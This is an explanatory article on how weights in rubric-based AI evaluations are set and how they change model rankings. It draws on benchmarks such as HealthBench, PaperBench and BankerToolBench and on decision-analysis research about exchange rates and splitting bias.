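# Where the weights in rubric-based AI evaluations come from and why they matter

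## What a weighted rubric is and what its weights mean

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Each criterion states one requirement, such as "advises the user to see a doctor", and has a weight, a number that determines how much meeting the requirement adds to the total score. Teachers have long marked exams this way. AI developers now use rubrics to grade language models' answers to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer that a program could check. For example, HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, uses criteria written by physicians. Developers can also train models on rubric scores through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that score higher.

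An answer's score depends on its marks, which record the requirements it meets, and on the weights set by whoever built the rubric. Different weights can change which model ranks first.

### How an answer gets its score

Grading begins with the judge, the person or language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that sends the judge one criterion at a time, so that a good impression on one point does not colour the verdict on the next. For a yes-or-no criterion the judge returns MET or UNMET, which the software turns into 1 or 0. It then multiplies each mark by the criterion's weight, adds up the products and divides by the total positive weight:

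score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / W

Here m is the number of criteria, sᵢ is the mark on criterion i (1 if the answer meets it, 0 if not), wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and W is the sum of all the positive weights. Take three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. An answer that meets the first and third scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. Some rubrics also have negative weights for faults, which lower the numerator but are not counted in W. A later section covers these penalties, and all weights are positive until then.

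Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* to turn rubrics into training rewards, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it the standard choice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the default as a plain sum or average of the marks, which becomes a weighted sum when the task specifies how important each criterion is. Giving every criterion the same weight is called uniform weighting.

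The formula divides by W because rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, and without the division a prompt with 20 criteria would offer far more points than one with 7. Dividing by W also means that only the ratios between weights matter. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 produce the same scores as 5, 3 and 2, so a builder can always rescale the weights to sum to 1, and then W drops out of the formula.

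A model's score is the average of the scores for all its answers. In HealthBench, every conversation counts equally toward that average, however many criteria it has, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. The same number of points can therefore affect the average by very different amounts. A ten-point criterion makes up half the score of a conversation with 20 positive points, but a tenth of the score of one with 100.

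Things are simpler when every prompt has the same criteria. One can then average the marks on each criterion first, which gives the model's pass rate, the share of prompts on which it meets that criterion. With weights that sum to 1, the model's score is the weighted sum of its pass rates:

model score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

where pᵢ is the pass rate on criterion i.

### Two models under two sets of weights

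Suppose a rubric has two criteria, safety and helpfulness, and two models have answered the same prompts. The figures are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on safety | 98% | 90% |
| Pass rate on helpfulness | 60% | 80% |
| Score with equal weights | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score with safety at 0.75 and helpfulness at 0.25 | 0.885 | 0.875 |

With equal weights, model A gets 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79 and model B gets 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.85, so B wins by 0.06. With the safety weight raised to 0.75, A gets 0.735 + 0.15 = 0.885 and B gets 0.675 + 0.20 = 0.875, so A wins by 0.01. The models' answers and marks are the same in both calculations, and only the weights differ.

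The same thing can happen with a single pair of answers. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to the question of how to get to campus. One names two ways of travelling and mentions what they cost, while the other picks one option and stays within twelve words. Each answer meets two of the four criteria and fails the two that the other meets. If the two criteria the first answer meets weigh 0.35 each and the other two weigh 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. They conclude that a rubric that lists these four criteria without specifying how to trade them off does not determine a winner.

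Leaving weights out and letting the judge decide does not avoid the problem. Pan and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave six openly available language models the exact marks of two answers on five criteria and told them to declare the comparison undecided if each answer beat the other on at least one criterion. The rule forbade majority voting. Depending on the model, the judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases a judge stuck with the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two, and in all 577 it had chosen the answer that won on more criteria, as uniform weighting would have. The failures are partly due to weak judges, since models with step-by-step reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But a judge that follows the rule perfectly returns "undecided" in these conflicts, so anyone who needs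 a winner still has to get a weighting from somewhere.

### Weights as exchange rates

The order of models A and B flips because the weights set how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. A leads by 8 percentage points on safety, and B leads by 20 on helpfulness. With equal weights, a point of safety is worth one point of helpfulness, so B ranks first. With weights of 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for helpfulness, a point of safety is worth three points of helpfulness. A's safety lead is then worth 24 points of helpfulness, more than B's lead of 20, so A ranks first.

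In general, if performance on criterion 1 changes by Δ₁ and performance on criterion 2 by Δ₂, the score stays the same only if w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ = 0, or Δ₂ = −(w₁/w₂) × Δ₁. The ratio w₁/w₂ is the amount of the second criterion that makes up for losing one unit of the first. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, calls weights "exchange rates" for this reason and compares unweighted scores to sums of money in different currencies, which have to be converted before they are added. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, uses the term "value trade-off" for how much one must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another.

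In some published rubrics, meeting a few lesser criteria can make up for failing a major one. Gunjal and colleagues label criteria as Essential, Important or Optional and assign these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 by hand. Because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1.0, an answer that fails an Essential criterion can regain all the lost credit by meeting one Important and one Optional criterion that it would otherwise have missed, although the label "Essential" suggests that other criteria can't make up for it. The researchers also write that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity. With these weights, one Essential criterion about facts outweighs three Optional criteria about style, but not four. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions for testing AI research assistants, has weights from 1 for a nice-to-have point to 3 for a core finding, so three nice-to-have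 points count as much as one core finding.

The people who built these rubrics might accept such trades, but they have made them whether or not they thought of them as trades. Builders who weight every criterion equally also make trades, at an exchange rate of one to one.

### Why this differs from importance

Most people who write about rubrics describe weights as measures of importance. Gunjal and colleagues speak of "relative importance", and *RAR²* (2026), on unreliable rubric rewards, defines an "importance weight" for each criterion. In everyday use, "importance" means something looser than an exchange rate. A person who says that safety is more important than helpfulness is comparing the two in general, without naming the amounts that an exchange rate needs.

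In the two-model example, the statement "safety is more important than helpfulness" fits any safety weight above 0.5. At 0.6, model B wins by 0.86 to 0.828, but at 0.75, model A wins. Two people who agree that safety is more important can therefore still rank the models in opposite orders.

Morton makes the point with the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?", which he considers ill-formed. One can sensibly ask how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives on average. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, go further and report that they regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them. There is a practical worry too. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly with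 British public-sector decisions in mind, warns that a criterion to do with safety may get a very high weight because of its name, even if the worst and best options barely differ on it. (The effect of such differences on weights has a section of its own below.)

Monat (2009) would keep the word "importance". *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* argues that people naturally think in terms of importance and are reluctant to revise such judgments, so analysts should instead change the scales on which they score the options. Even Morton and Fasolo accept that questions about importance may capture something psychologically real, though not a weight in the formula's sense.

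People also misread the weights in a finished model as measures of importance. Morton mentions decision makers who look at such a model and ask why safety has such a low weight. A low weight doesn't necessarily mean that anyone thinks safety is unimportant, because the weight is a conversion factor that depends on what one unit of the safety score stands for. He suggests calling it the weight of a particular scale rather than the weight of safety.

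### The same formula in decision analysis

People were adding up weighted criteria long before language models existed. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) studies how to compare options on several criteria at once, including how to obtain weights from people. Governments and companies use it when their objectives conflict. A British committee, for instance, used it to compare ways of disposing of radioactive waste. In its standard form, the overall value of an option is V = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …, where each v is the option's score on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and the weights sum to 1. Morton and Fasolo apply it to five London flats, with weights of 0.38 for cost, 0.32 for closeness to work, 0.11 for character and 0.19 for space. The winning flat scores 50, 70, 100 and 65 on these, for a total of 65, though it is not the cheapest, the closest or the largest. The rubric formula is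 the same, with models in place of flats and pass rates in place of scores.

In MCDA, the score v stands for strength of preference, and analysts obtain it by asking people how much each improvement is worth to them. In Morton's example of a house purchase, cutting the price from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth as much to the buyer as cutting it further to £120,000, although the second cut is 50% larger. Someone who puts raw pass rates into the formula skips this step and assumes that every percentage point is worth the same. A rise in safety from 90% to 91% then counts as much as a rise from 99% to 100%, which removes the last remaining failures. Treating the two rises as equal may be reasonable, but it is a value judgment that can't be derived from the pass rates.

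### When adding is legitimate

Adding weighted scores makes sense only if preferences over one criterion do not depend on the level of the others, a condition decision analysts call preferential independence. The Government Analysis Function's strict version requires the trade-off between any two criteria to be the same whatever the level of performance on a third. As a simple test, it suggests that the condition has probably failed if people hesitate to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion.

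With only two criteria, there is no third one to vary, so Morton sets out a different requirement, the Reidemeister condition. Suppose a house buyer would pay the same extra sum for either of two enlargements, one to a small house and one to a large house. If the buyer would pay some other sum for the first enlargement when starting from a higher price, the condition requires that they be willing to pay that other sum for the second too. Given some technical assumptions, a weighted sum can represent a person's preferences if and only if this always holds.

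Independence can fail. A home buyer may want a park or a swimming pool nearby but care much less about one if they already have the other. Health economists value a treatment by the years of life it adds and the quality of those years. They multiply the two because adding them would give credit for excellent health that lasts no time.

AI rubrics contain dependencies of the same kind. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that credit for using evidence should shrink when the facts behind the evidence are wrong, and that a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply mainly when the answer gives medical advice. A plain weighted sum ignores both conditions. When a criterion's prerequisite is missing, their scoring method keeps 60% of the criterion's credit if the dependency is weak and 20% if it is strong. A 7-billion-parameter model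 trained with this reward averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks, against 66.4 with the plain weighted sum. With a cruder version that cancelled dependent credit entirely, the average was 64.0. These results come from training, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a weighted sum is suitable for comparing finished models, but they suggest that the dependencies are real and that a crude correction can be worse than none.

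In other settings, adding seems to fit well. Rao and Callison-Burch had 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions, along with the teaching assistants' scores but not the weights. They inferred the weights by regression, and for three of the four questions a weighted sum of the yes-or-no marks accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the scores. Presumably the assistants were using a points sheet, where the score is calculated by adding.

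With equal weights on safety and helpfulness, a fluent and useful answer to a request that the model should have refused scores 0.5, and so does a safe answer that helps nobody. Many people would say that the worth of helpfulness there depends on whether the answer is safe, which is the kind of dependence the test checks for. If helpfulness earned credit only in safe answers, model B's pass rate on helpfulness would drop from 80% to between 70% and 80%, depending on how often its unsafe answers were also helpful, and model A's from 60% to between 58% and 60%. B would still win with equal weights and A would still win with safety weighted at 0.75, so the reversal does not depend on this flaw in the formula.

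A builder who finds such a dependency can often replace the two criteria with one, which is simpler than using a new formula. Morton advises replacing the park and the swimming pool with the more basic thing the buyer wants, a place to exercise. In a rubric, "gets the facts right" and "cites evidence" could likewise become a single criterion, "supports its claims with accurate evidence".

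## Who sets the weights in current AI rubrics

In published AI rubrics, the person who sets the weights may be a physician, a research engineer, one of a team of bankers, or a researcher who picks four numbers for a whole dataset. Some builders leave the choice to a language model or a statistical method, which a later section covers. Published accounts usually report who chose the weights and what scale they used, but seldom what question they were answering. That question affects whether the weights can serve as exchange rates between criteria.

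### Experts who give points to each criterion

Physicians set the weights in HealthBench. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public reimplementation of the benchmark, reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, more than 48,000 in all, and each criterion has a point value. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that these values run from −10 to +10, with negative points for misinformation and harmful suggestions.

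In the documentation's example, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin but is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. An answer can earn points for explaining why patients need insulin (5), giving instructions for safety monitoring (7), addressing her fear of needles (6) and telling her to consult her healthcare provider about doses (4). An answer that does all this gets 22 out of 22. Without the safety instructions it gets 15/22, or 0.68, and without the part about needles it gets 16/22, or 0.73. Safety monitoring is therefore worth only slightly more than reassurance about needles. A physician could defend that, since a patient who is too frightened to inject insulin won't benefit from it. But the documentation doesn't include the reasons for the points or the question that the physicians answered when they set them, so a reader can't tell whether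 anyone intended the two weights to be so close.

No one had to decide how much accuracy should count in HealthBench as a whole. Accuracy's overall weight depends on how many accuracy criteria the physicians wrote, how many points each one has, and how many other points are available in the same conversations. According to the documentation, 33% of the criteria concern accuracy, 39% completeness and 8% communication quality, but these are shares of the criteria rather than of the points.

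Some benchmarks with similar scales have published more about their instructions for choosing weights. *PanCanBench* (2026), which covers questions about pancreatic cancer, tells its rubric designers to give each item up to 10 points "reflecting its importance". For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in finance and law, experts picked whole numbers from −10 to 10, excluding 0, using a description of each range. Scores from 8 to 10 are for "critically important" criteria, without which an answer would fail to address the prompt adequately. That description helps an expert choose between a 5 and a 9 but not between an 8 and a 10, even though a 10 counts for a quarter more than an 8.

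*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, is more explicit about its weights. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion by its importance to a perfect response. The scale runs from −3 to +3 without a zero, and each step has a name and a definition. Unusually, the paper also reports how often the experts used each weight. They gave +2 to 45.9% of the criteria, +3 to 32.8% and +1 to 12.6%. Almost four-fifths of the criteria therefore have a weight of +2 or +3, so the weights vary less in practice than the scale allows.

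All of these are questions about importance, which decision analysts distrust. Such questions probably do less harm here than they would with broad criteria like safety and helpfulness. A yes-or-no criterion can change only from unmet to met, so someone who rates "addresses her fear of needles" has a definite change in mind. Comparisons between criteria are weaker, because people who rate one criterion at a time aren't prompted to check the trade-offs that the points imply.

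A rubric can follow HealthBench's format without taking its weights from physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarising clinical evidence, uses that format, but its author drafted the first version's rubrics alone, so the current scores depend on weights chosen by one person. Physicians are now reviewing the rubrics, marking each criterion as keep, edit, delete or unsure, and the author plans to publish the changes along with new scores.

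### Weights within a tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research from scratch. It has rubrics for 20 conference papers, with 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total. Each rubric is a tree. The root is the goal of reproducing the paper's core contributions, the branches divide that goal into parts, and the leaves are requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the original paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds.

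Every node has a weight, set by hand, for its importance relative to the other nodes under the same parent. Starace and colleagues add that the weight does not necessarily reflect how difficult the requirement is to implement. A simple step can outweigh a week of programming if it matters more to the paper. They weight nodes this way because it rewards agents for working on the more important parts first. They describe how they made the rubrics but do not give the wording of any question about weights.

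The judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and repeating this up to the root gives the final score. To find out how much one leaf contributes, first divide each node's weight by the total weight of all the nodes under the same parent. The result is the node's share of its parent. The leaf's final weight is the product of all the shares on its path:

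final weight = (leaf's share of its parent) × (parent's share of its own parent) × … × (top branch's share of the root)

Here is a small tree in the style of PaperBench, with invented weights:

| Branch (weight) | Share of root | Leaf (weight) | Share of branch | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method implemented (3) | 3/6 | Model architecture (2) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Method implemented (3) | 3/6 | Training procedure (1) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
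| Experiments run (1) | 1/6 | All experiments completed (1) | 1 | 1/6 |
| Results match (2) | 2/6 | Main comparison (3) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Results match (2) | 2/6 | Secondary comparison (1) | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The five final weights add up to 1, and a flat list with these weights gives the same scores as the tree. Suppose an agent implements the method and runs the experiments but matches only the secondary comparison. Its three branches score 1, 1 and 1/4, so the root scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4) / 6 = 0.75. The final weights of the four leaves it passed give the same score, 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.75.

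A leaf's own weight can be a misleading guide to how much the leaf counts. The main comparison has a weight of 3, the highest of any leaf, yet it counts for less than the model architecture, which has a weight of 2. Of the three leaves with a weight of 1, two count for 1/6 of the score and the other for 1/12. Changing a weight near the root also affects every leaf. If the builder raises the weight of "results match" from 2 to 4, the main comparison rises from 1/4 to 3/8 of the score and the model architecture falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so their order reverses even though their own weights stay the same.

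Real PaperBench trees are deeper. In a rubric for a paper on reinforcement learning, a leaf several levels below the root checks whether the code sorts rewards into 32 bins. Whoever weights that leaf compares it with a handful of siblings. This is surely easier than comparing it with hundreds of other leaves, but a builder who compares only siblings may never see the final weights.

The benchmark's overall score adds another level of weighting because it averages the 20 papers' scores equally. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves and the largest has 1,963, so an average leaf in the smallest counts about 28 times as much toward the overall score as one in the largest.

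The weights in PaperBench also determine how much credit an agent gets for an unfinished replication. Starace and colleagues note that they could have used only leaves that check results, since matching a paper's results replicates it by definition. They added leaves for writing and running the code so that agents could earn partial credit. Only 566 of the 8,316 leaves check results. In the invented tree, an agent that matches no results can still score 2/3. Whether that is too generous depends on how much the reader values half-finished work, which is separate from how important the code is to the paper. The researchers write that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

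### Weights that several experts must accept

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) required at least four experienced bankers to agree on the criteria and weights for each task. The benchmark has 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in Excel, and 172 bankers helped create them. The rubrics average 150 criteria, each labeled "nice to have", "minor", "major" or "critical" and worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points respectively.

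Early in the project, committees of bankers struggled to reach a consensus, and their rubrics "varied haphazardly between similar tasks". Lau and colleagues then gave the bankers draft criteria from a language model, templates for common task types, and target weights for six categories. The targets came from senior bankers' initial judgment of each category's importance, with technical correctness at the top. From then on, one banker wrote the rubric and a second reviewed it until both were satisfied. Two final reviewers then accepted or rejected the whole task.

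This kind of agreement is weaker than it may sound. The reviewers were given a finished draft that already included weights, and they also had to check the prompt, the files and the model solution. Four people can accept the same draft even if each would have chosen different weights alone, and the trouble in the early committees suggests that these bankers might have. The 84.6% agreement between two bankers that Lau and colleagues report is about whether a piece of work met a criterion, not how much the criterion should count. The 93.9% agreement rate in *PRBench* likewise comes from an independent expert who reviewed each finished rubric and judged whether its criteria were clear and valid.

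The bankers applied a definite test to one label, reviewing every critical criterion to make sure that work that failed it would be unacceptable to share with a client. This is a good way to decide which criteria are critical, but it doesn't explain why their weight should be 10. At that weight, meeting two major criteria can still make up for failing a critical one, the same problem as with the Essential label in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Lau and colleagues describe the weights as professional judgment. They also checked whether other weights would change the ranking of the models, as a later section describes.

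Some evidence suggests that the category weights do what the senior bankers wanted. In a blinded study, bankers compared 30 pairs of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had similar scores. Leaving out ties, the bankers preferred the higher-scoring model's work for accuracy 82.6% of the time, but for formatting only 51.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Lau and colleagues say this is by design, because the senior bankers wanted technical correctness to weigh the most. Someone who cares mainly about presentation would need different weights.

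### From labels to numbers

The bankers sorted criteria under four labels, but giving those labels weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 was a separate decision. Lau and colleagues don't explain these weights, except to say that other rubric-based frameworks are similar.

The choice of numbers matters because labels only put criteria in order, while a weighted sum depends on the ratios between the weights. Suppose one answer meets a single critical criterion, and another meets one major and one minor criterion. With the bankers' numbers, the first answer wins by 10 points to 8. If the labels counted for 4, 3, 2 and 1, the second would win by 5 to 4, even though both sets of numbers respect the order of the labels. Experts could therefore agree on every label without settling which answer is better. That depends on how the labels are turned into numbers, a weighting decision in which the experts who chose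 the labels may have no part.

Projects weight their labels differently even when the labels are nearly the same. In BankerToolBench, a nice-to-have criterion is worth a tenth of a critical one. In ResearcherBench and MoReBench, the lowest label is worth a third of the highest. Rao and Callison-Burch credit ResearcherBench's rubrics to experienced AI researchers.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model chose the label for each criterion, and the researchers chose the weight for each label. Essential criteria count for 1.0, Important ones for 0.7 and Optional ones for 0.3. A fourth label, Pitfall, covers common mistakes that an answer should avoid, and counts for 0.8 in the first version of the paper and 0.9 in a later one. Gunjal and colleagues call the numbers a "simple default scheme" and don't justify them, except to say that missing a pitfall should bring a higher penalty. These four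 numbers weight all of the roughly 305,000 criteria in their two training datasets, on medicine and science.

An example from the medical dataset shows what this conversion can change. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The rubric has its own numbers alongside the labels: 5 for Essential criteria, 4 or 3 for Important ones, 2 for the Optional one and −1 for the Pitfall. The default scheme turns both the 4 and the 3 into 0.7, so the Important criteria no longer differ in weight. It also raises the Pitfall's weight, ignoring the sign, from a fifth of an Essential criterion's to at least four-fifths. The Pitfall concerns the safety risk of correcting the acidity too quickly. Whether that risk counts as minor or major depends on a general rule that the researchers wrote without this patient in mind.

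Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model using rubrics without weights. It scored 37.6% on a subset of HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for a model trained with the full rubrics. But the judge in that experiment read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating, so it could balance the criteria in its own way. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 are good weights for a weighted sum.

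A rubric can also combine labels and trees. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, assigns criteria one of four importance levels and gives each category a fixed weight. Formulas get 12% of the total and documentation 4%. Each of these categories has ten criteria, so when all of them apply, the average formula criterion counts for 1.2% of the total and the average documentation criterion for 0.4%. The paper also reports that final weights range from 0.08% for having the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation, which lets readers judge the tradeoffs between criteria without calculating the weights themselves.

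### When nobody chooses

If nobody sets weights, every criterion usually counts the same. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls plain averaging the simplest and most transparent of the common ways to combine criteria. According to the survey, people often use it when they consider all the criteria equally important. But a builder who has never thought about weights ends up with the same formula, so readers can't tell whether the equal weighting was deliberate unless the builder explains it.

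Gunjal and colleagues used one training method that applied the same generic criteria, weighted equally, to every prompt. The resulting model scored 24.7% on the HealthBench subset. Models trained on weighted sums of criteria written for each prompt scored 25.6% and 29.8%. Since the criteria differed as well as the weights, the lower score is not evidence against equal weighting.

With uniform weighting, nobody has to defend a scale, and nobody can favour a model by adjusting the weights. But serious and trivial faults count equally. In one BankerToolBench task, an AI agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to a company's revenue. In another, an agent used Netflix's red in a slide deck that should have had a bank's standard blue. If every criterion had the same weight, a criterion about the colour would count as much as one about the revenue.

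The table below compares the cases. MoReBench is included because it published what it asked its experts.

| Rubric | Who chose the numbers | Scale | Question asked | Justification published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians, separately for each conversation | −10 to +10 | Absent from Inspect Evals' documentation | None in that documentation |
| PaperBench | Two research engineers, with a check by one of the paper's authors | Weights relative to siblings | No wording given; the weights stand for importance, not necessarily difficulty | Rewards work on the more important parts; other versions "no less valid" |
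| BankerToolBench | At least four bankers per task, with category targets from senior bankers | 1, 3, 5, 10 | No wording given; failing a critical criterion must make the work unacceptable to share with clients | Professional judgment; no reason for the four numbers |
| Rubrics as Rewards | The researchers, after a language model had chosen the labels | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, and 0.8 or 0.9 for pitfalls | None put to experts; the model labelled each criterion by importance | A "simple default scheme" |
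| MoReBench | 53 experts in moral philosophy, with a second expert's review | −3 to +3, without 0 | How important is the criterion to creating a perfect response? | A definition for each weight |
| Uniform weighting | Nobody, or a builder who wants equality | The same weight for every criterion | None | Often none; simplicity and transparency in the survey |

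## How dividing a goal into more criteria changes its weight

Under uniform weighting, every criterion counts equally, so whoever writes the list determines each goal's weight by choosing how many criteria to give it. A goal with three criteria counts three times as much as a goal with one. Builders who choose weights by hand could cancel this out by giving each of the three criteria a smaller weight, but experiments since the 1980s suggest that people often fail to do so.

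### Counting criteria

Suppose the builder of the two-model rubric replaces the safety criterion with three narrower ones: refusing dangerous requests, warning about risks, and referring emergencies to professionals. Helpfulness stays a single criterion. Each model passes each new criterion as often as it passed the old one, so the change adds no information about either model. With uniform weighting, each of the four criteria has a weight of 1/4, which gives safety a total of 3/4. Model A now wins, although it lost when each goal had one criterion. If the builder divides helpfulness into three instead, B wins by more than before.

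| Criteria in the rubric | Total weight of safety | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for safety, one for helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Two for safety, one for helpfulness | 0.67 | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| Three for safety, one for helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| One for safety, three for helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.695 | 0.825 |

Since B's lead on helpfulness is two and a half times A's lead on safety, A wins only if the rubric has more than two and a half safety criteria for every helpfulness criterion. A builder could write that many safety criteria without considering how much safety should count, perhaps because safety problems are easier to list.

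Narrow criteria may be easier to judge, and separate pass rates show where a model fails. But a goal can be divided without gaining weight. If each of the three safety criteria gets a weight of 1/6 and helpfulness gets 1/2, the scores return to 0.79 and 0.85. The fixed category weights in MBABench-2.0 and the tree in PaperBench provide this kind of safeguard, but HealthBench's point system does not. If a physician writes two criteria about a patient's fear of needles, each worth as many points as a single criterion would have been, the credit for addressing that fear doubles.

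### Why detail attracts weight

Decision analysts use the term "splitting bias" for people's tendency to give a goal more total weight when it is divided into more criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked participants to weight the criteria in value trees, which divide a broad goal into a hierarchy of narrower criteria. Each tree had three objectives, with three to six criteria under them in total. With several weighting methods, participants gave the more detailed parts of a tree significantly more weight than the less detailed parts.

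The bias was somewhat weaker with holistic methods, in which people judge whole options and the analyst infers the weights from their judgments, than when people weighted each criterion separately. One plausible reason is that people who judge whole options don't have to assign a number to every criterion, so an extra criterion is less likely to be given weight.

Weber and colleagues attribute the bias to salience, because criteria that are spelled out come to mind more easily. This doesn't settle which set of weights is wrong. A person who sees only the word "safety" may forget about emergencies and give safety too little weight, and the detailed list would then correct the mistake. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) point out in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* that when two methods produce different weights, nobody can know which set better reflects what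 people want. But the weight of a goal should equal the sum of the weights of its parts, so if the two differ, at least one of them misstates the person's preferences.

In one experiment in Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), participants weighted two objectives, one divided into two parts and the other into four. The weights of the four parts added up to 0.64 on average. When participants weighted the objectives whole, neither averaged more than 0.53, so the division added at least 0.11 to the four-part objective's weight. If all six parts had received equal weights, that objective would have had 0.67, only slightly more than it got.

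The effect has been hard to remove. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five experiments on splitting bias, and all five found that people gave different weights to divided and undivided goals. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested whether instruction and training would help local residents and university students avoid the bias in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even though participants had been told to avoid it. Some students treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to make the sums match. This is a problem for any such test, because matching sums are then weak evidence of what people value. Pöyhönen is more hopeful and reports that people who had learned more about the method showed less bias, but the groups were small and she calls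 the results preliminary.

### What averages conceal

Most of this evidence is averaged over groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages do not describe individuals. Suppose three people each give safety a weight of 0.5. After safety is divided into more criteria, one of them raises its total weight to 0.8 and the others keep it at 0.5. The average rises to 0.6, but two of the three people showed no bias. The experiment with the 0.64 average included at least one person whose weight barely changed, from 0.77 for the whole objective to a total of 0.79 for its four parts.

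Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen add that averaging different people's weights tends to make the weights more even. If one person gives safety 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, although neither person thinks the two are equally important.

This objection limits what the averages can show, but it doesn't account for the bias. If the same people weight both versions of a list and each of them is consistent, the averages will be consistent too. So if the average shifts, some people must have changed their weights, though the average doesn't show how many did or whether they all moved in the same direction.

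In a later experiment that looked at individuals, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that dividing a criterion can raise or lower its weight and can change which criterion ranks highest (*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, 2001). They suggest that the numbers people give mostly reflect how they rank the criteria, and only partly how strong their preferences are. If so, adding criteria changes every share, because the weights must sum to 1.

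An invented example shows how this can work in both directions. Suppose two people only convey rankings, so that the lowest-ranked criterion gets 1 point, the next 2, and so on. Both rank safety above helpfulness, which gives safety 2 points out of 3, or 0.67. But the first person really values safety at 0.6 and helpfulness at 0.4, while the second values them at 0.8 and 0.2. Now divide safety into three criteria of nearly equal value:

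- For the first person, each safety criterion is worth about 0.2, less than helpfulness. Helpfulness moves to the top with 4 of the 10 points, and safety's total falls from 0.67 to 0.60.
- For the second person, each safety criterion is worth about 0.27, more than helpfulness. Helpfulness stays at the bottom with 1 of the 10 points, and safety's total rises from 0.67 to 0.90.

Neither person has changed their mind. A builder therefore can't correct for the division by cutting the more detailed goal's weight by a fixed percentage, because that would make the error worse for some people.

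### Starting from equal weights

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a correction for each person separately. Their model assumes that people start by dividing the weight equally among the criteria in front of them and then adjust toward what they prefer, but not far enough. Psychologists call this "anchor and adjust". The weights end up closer together than the person's real preferences. A simplified version of the idea is:

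stated weight = a × equal share + (1 − a) × preferred weight

Here a measures how strongly the equal starting point influences the stated weight. At 0 it has no influence, and at 1 the person never adjusts from it, so every criterion gets the same weight. A goal's equal share is its number of criteria divided by the total number in the list. Dividing the goal into more criteria therefore raises its equal share and, with it, its stated weight.

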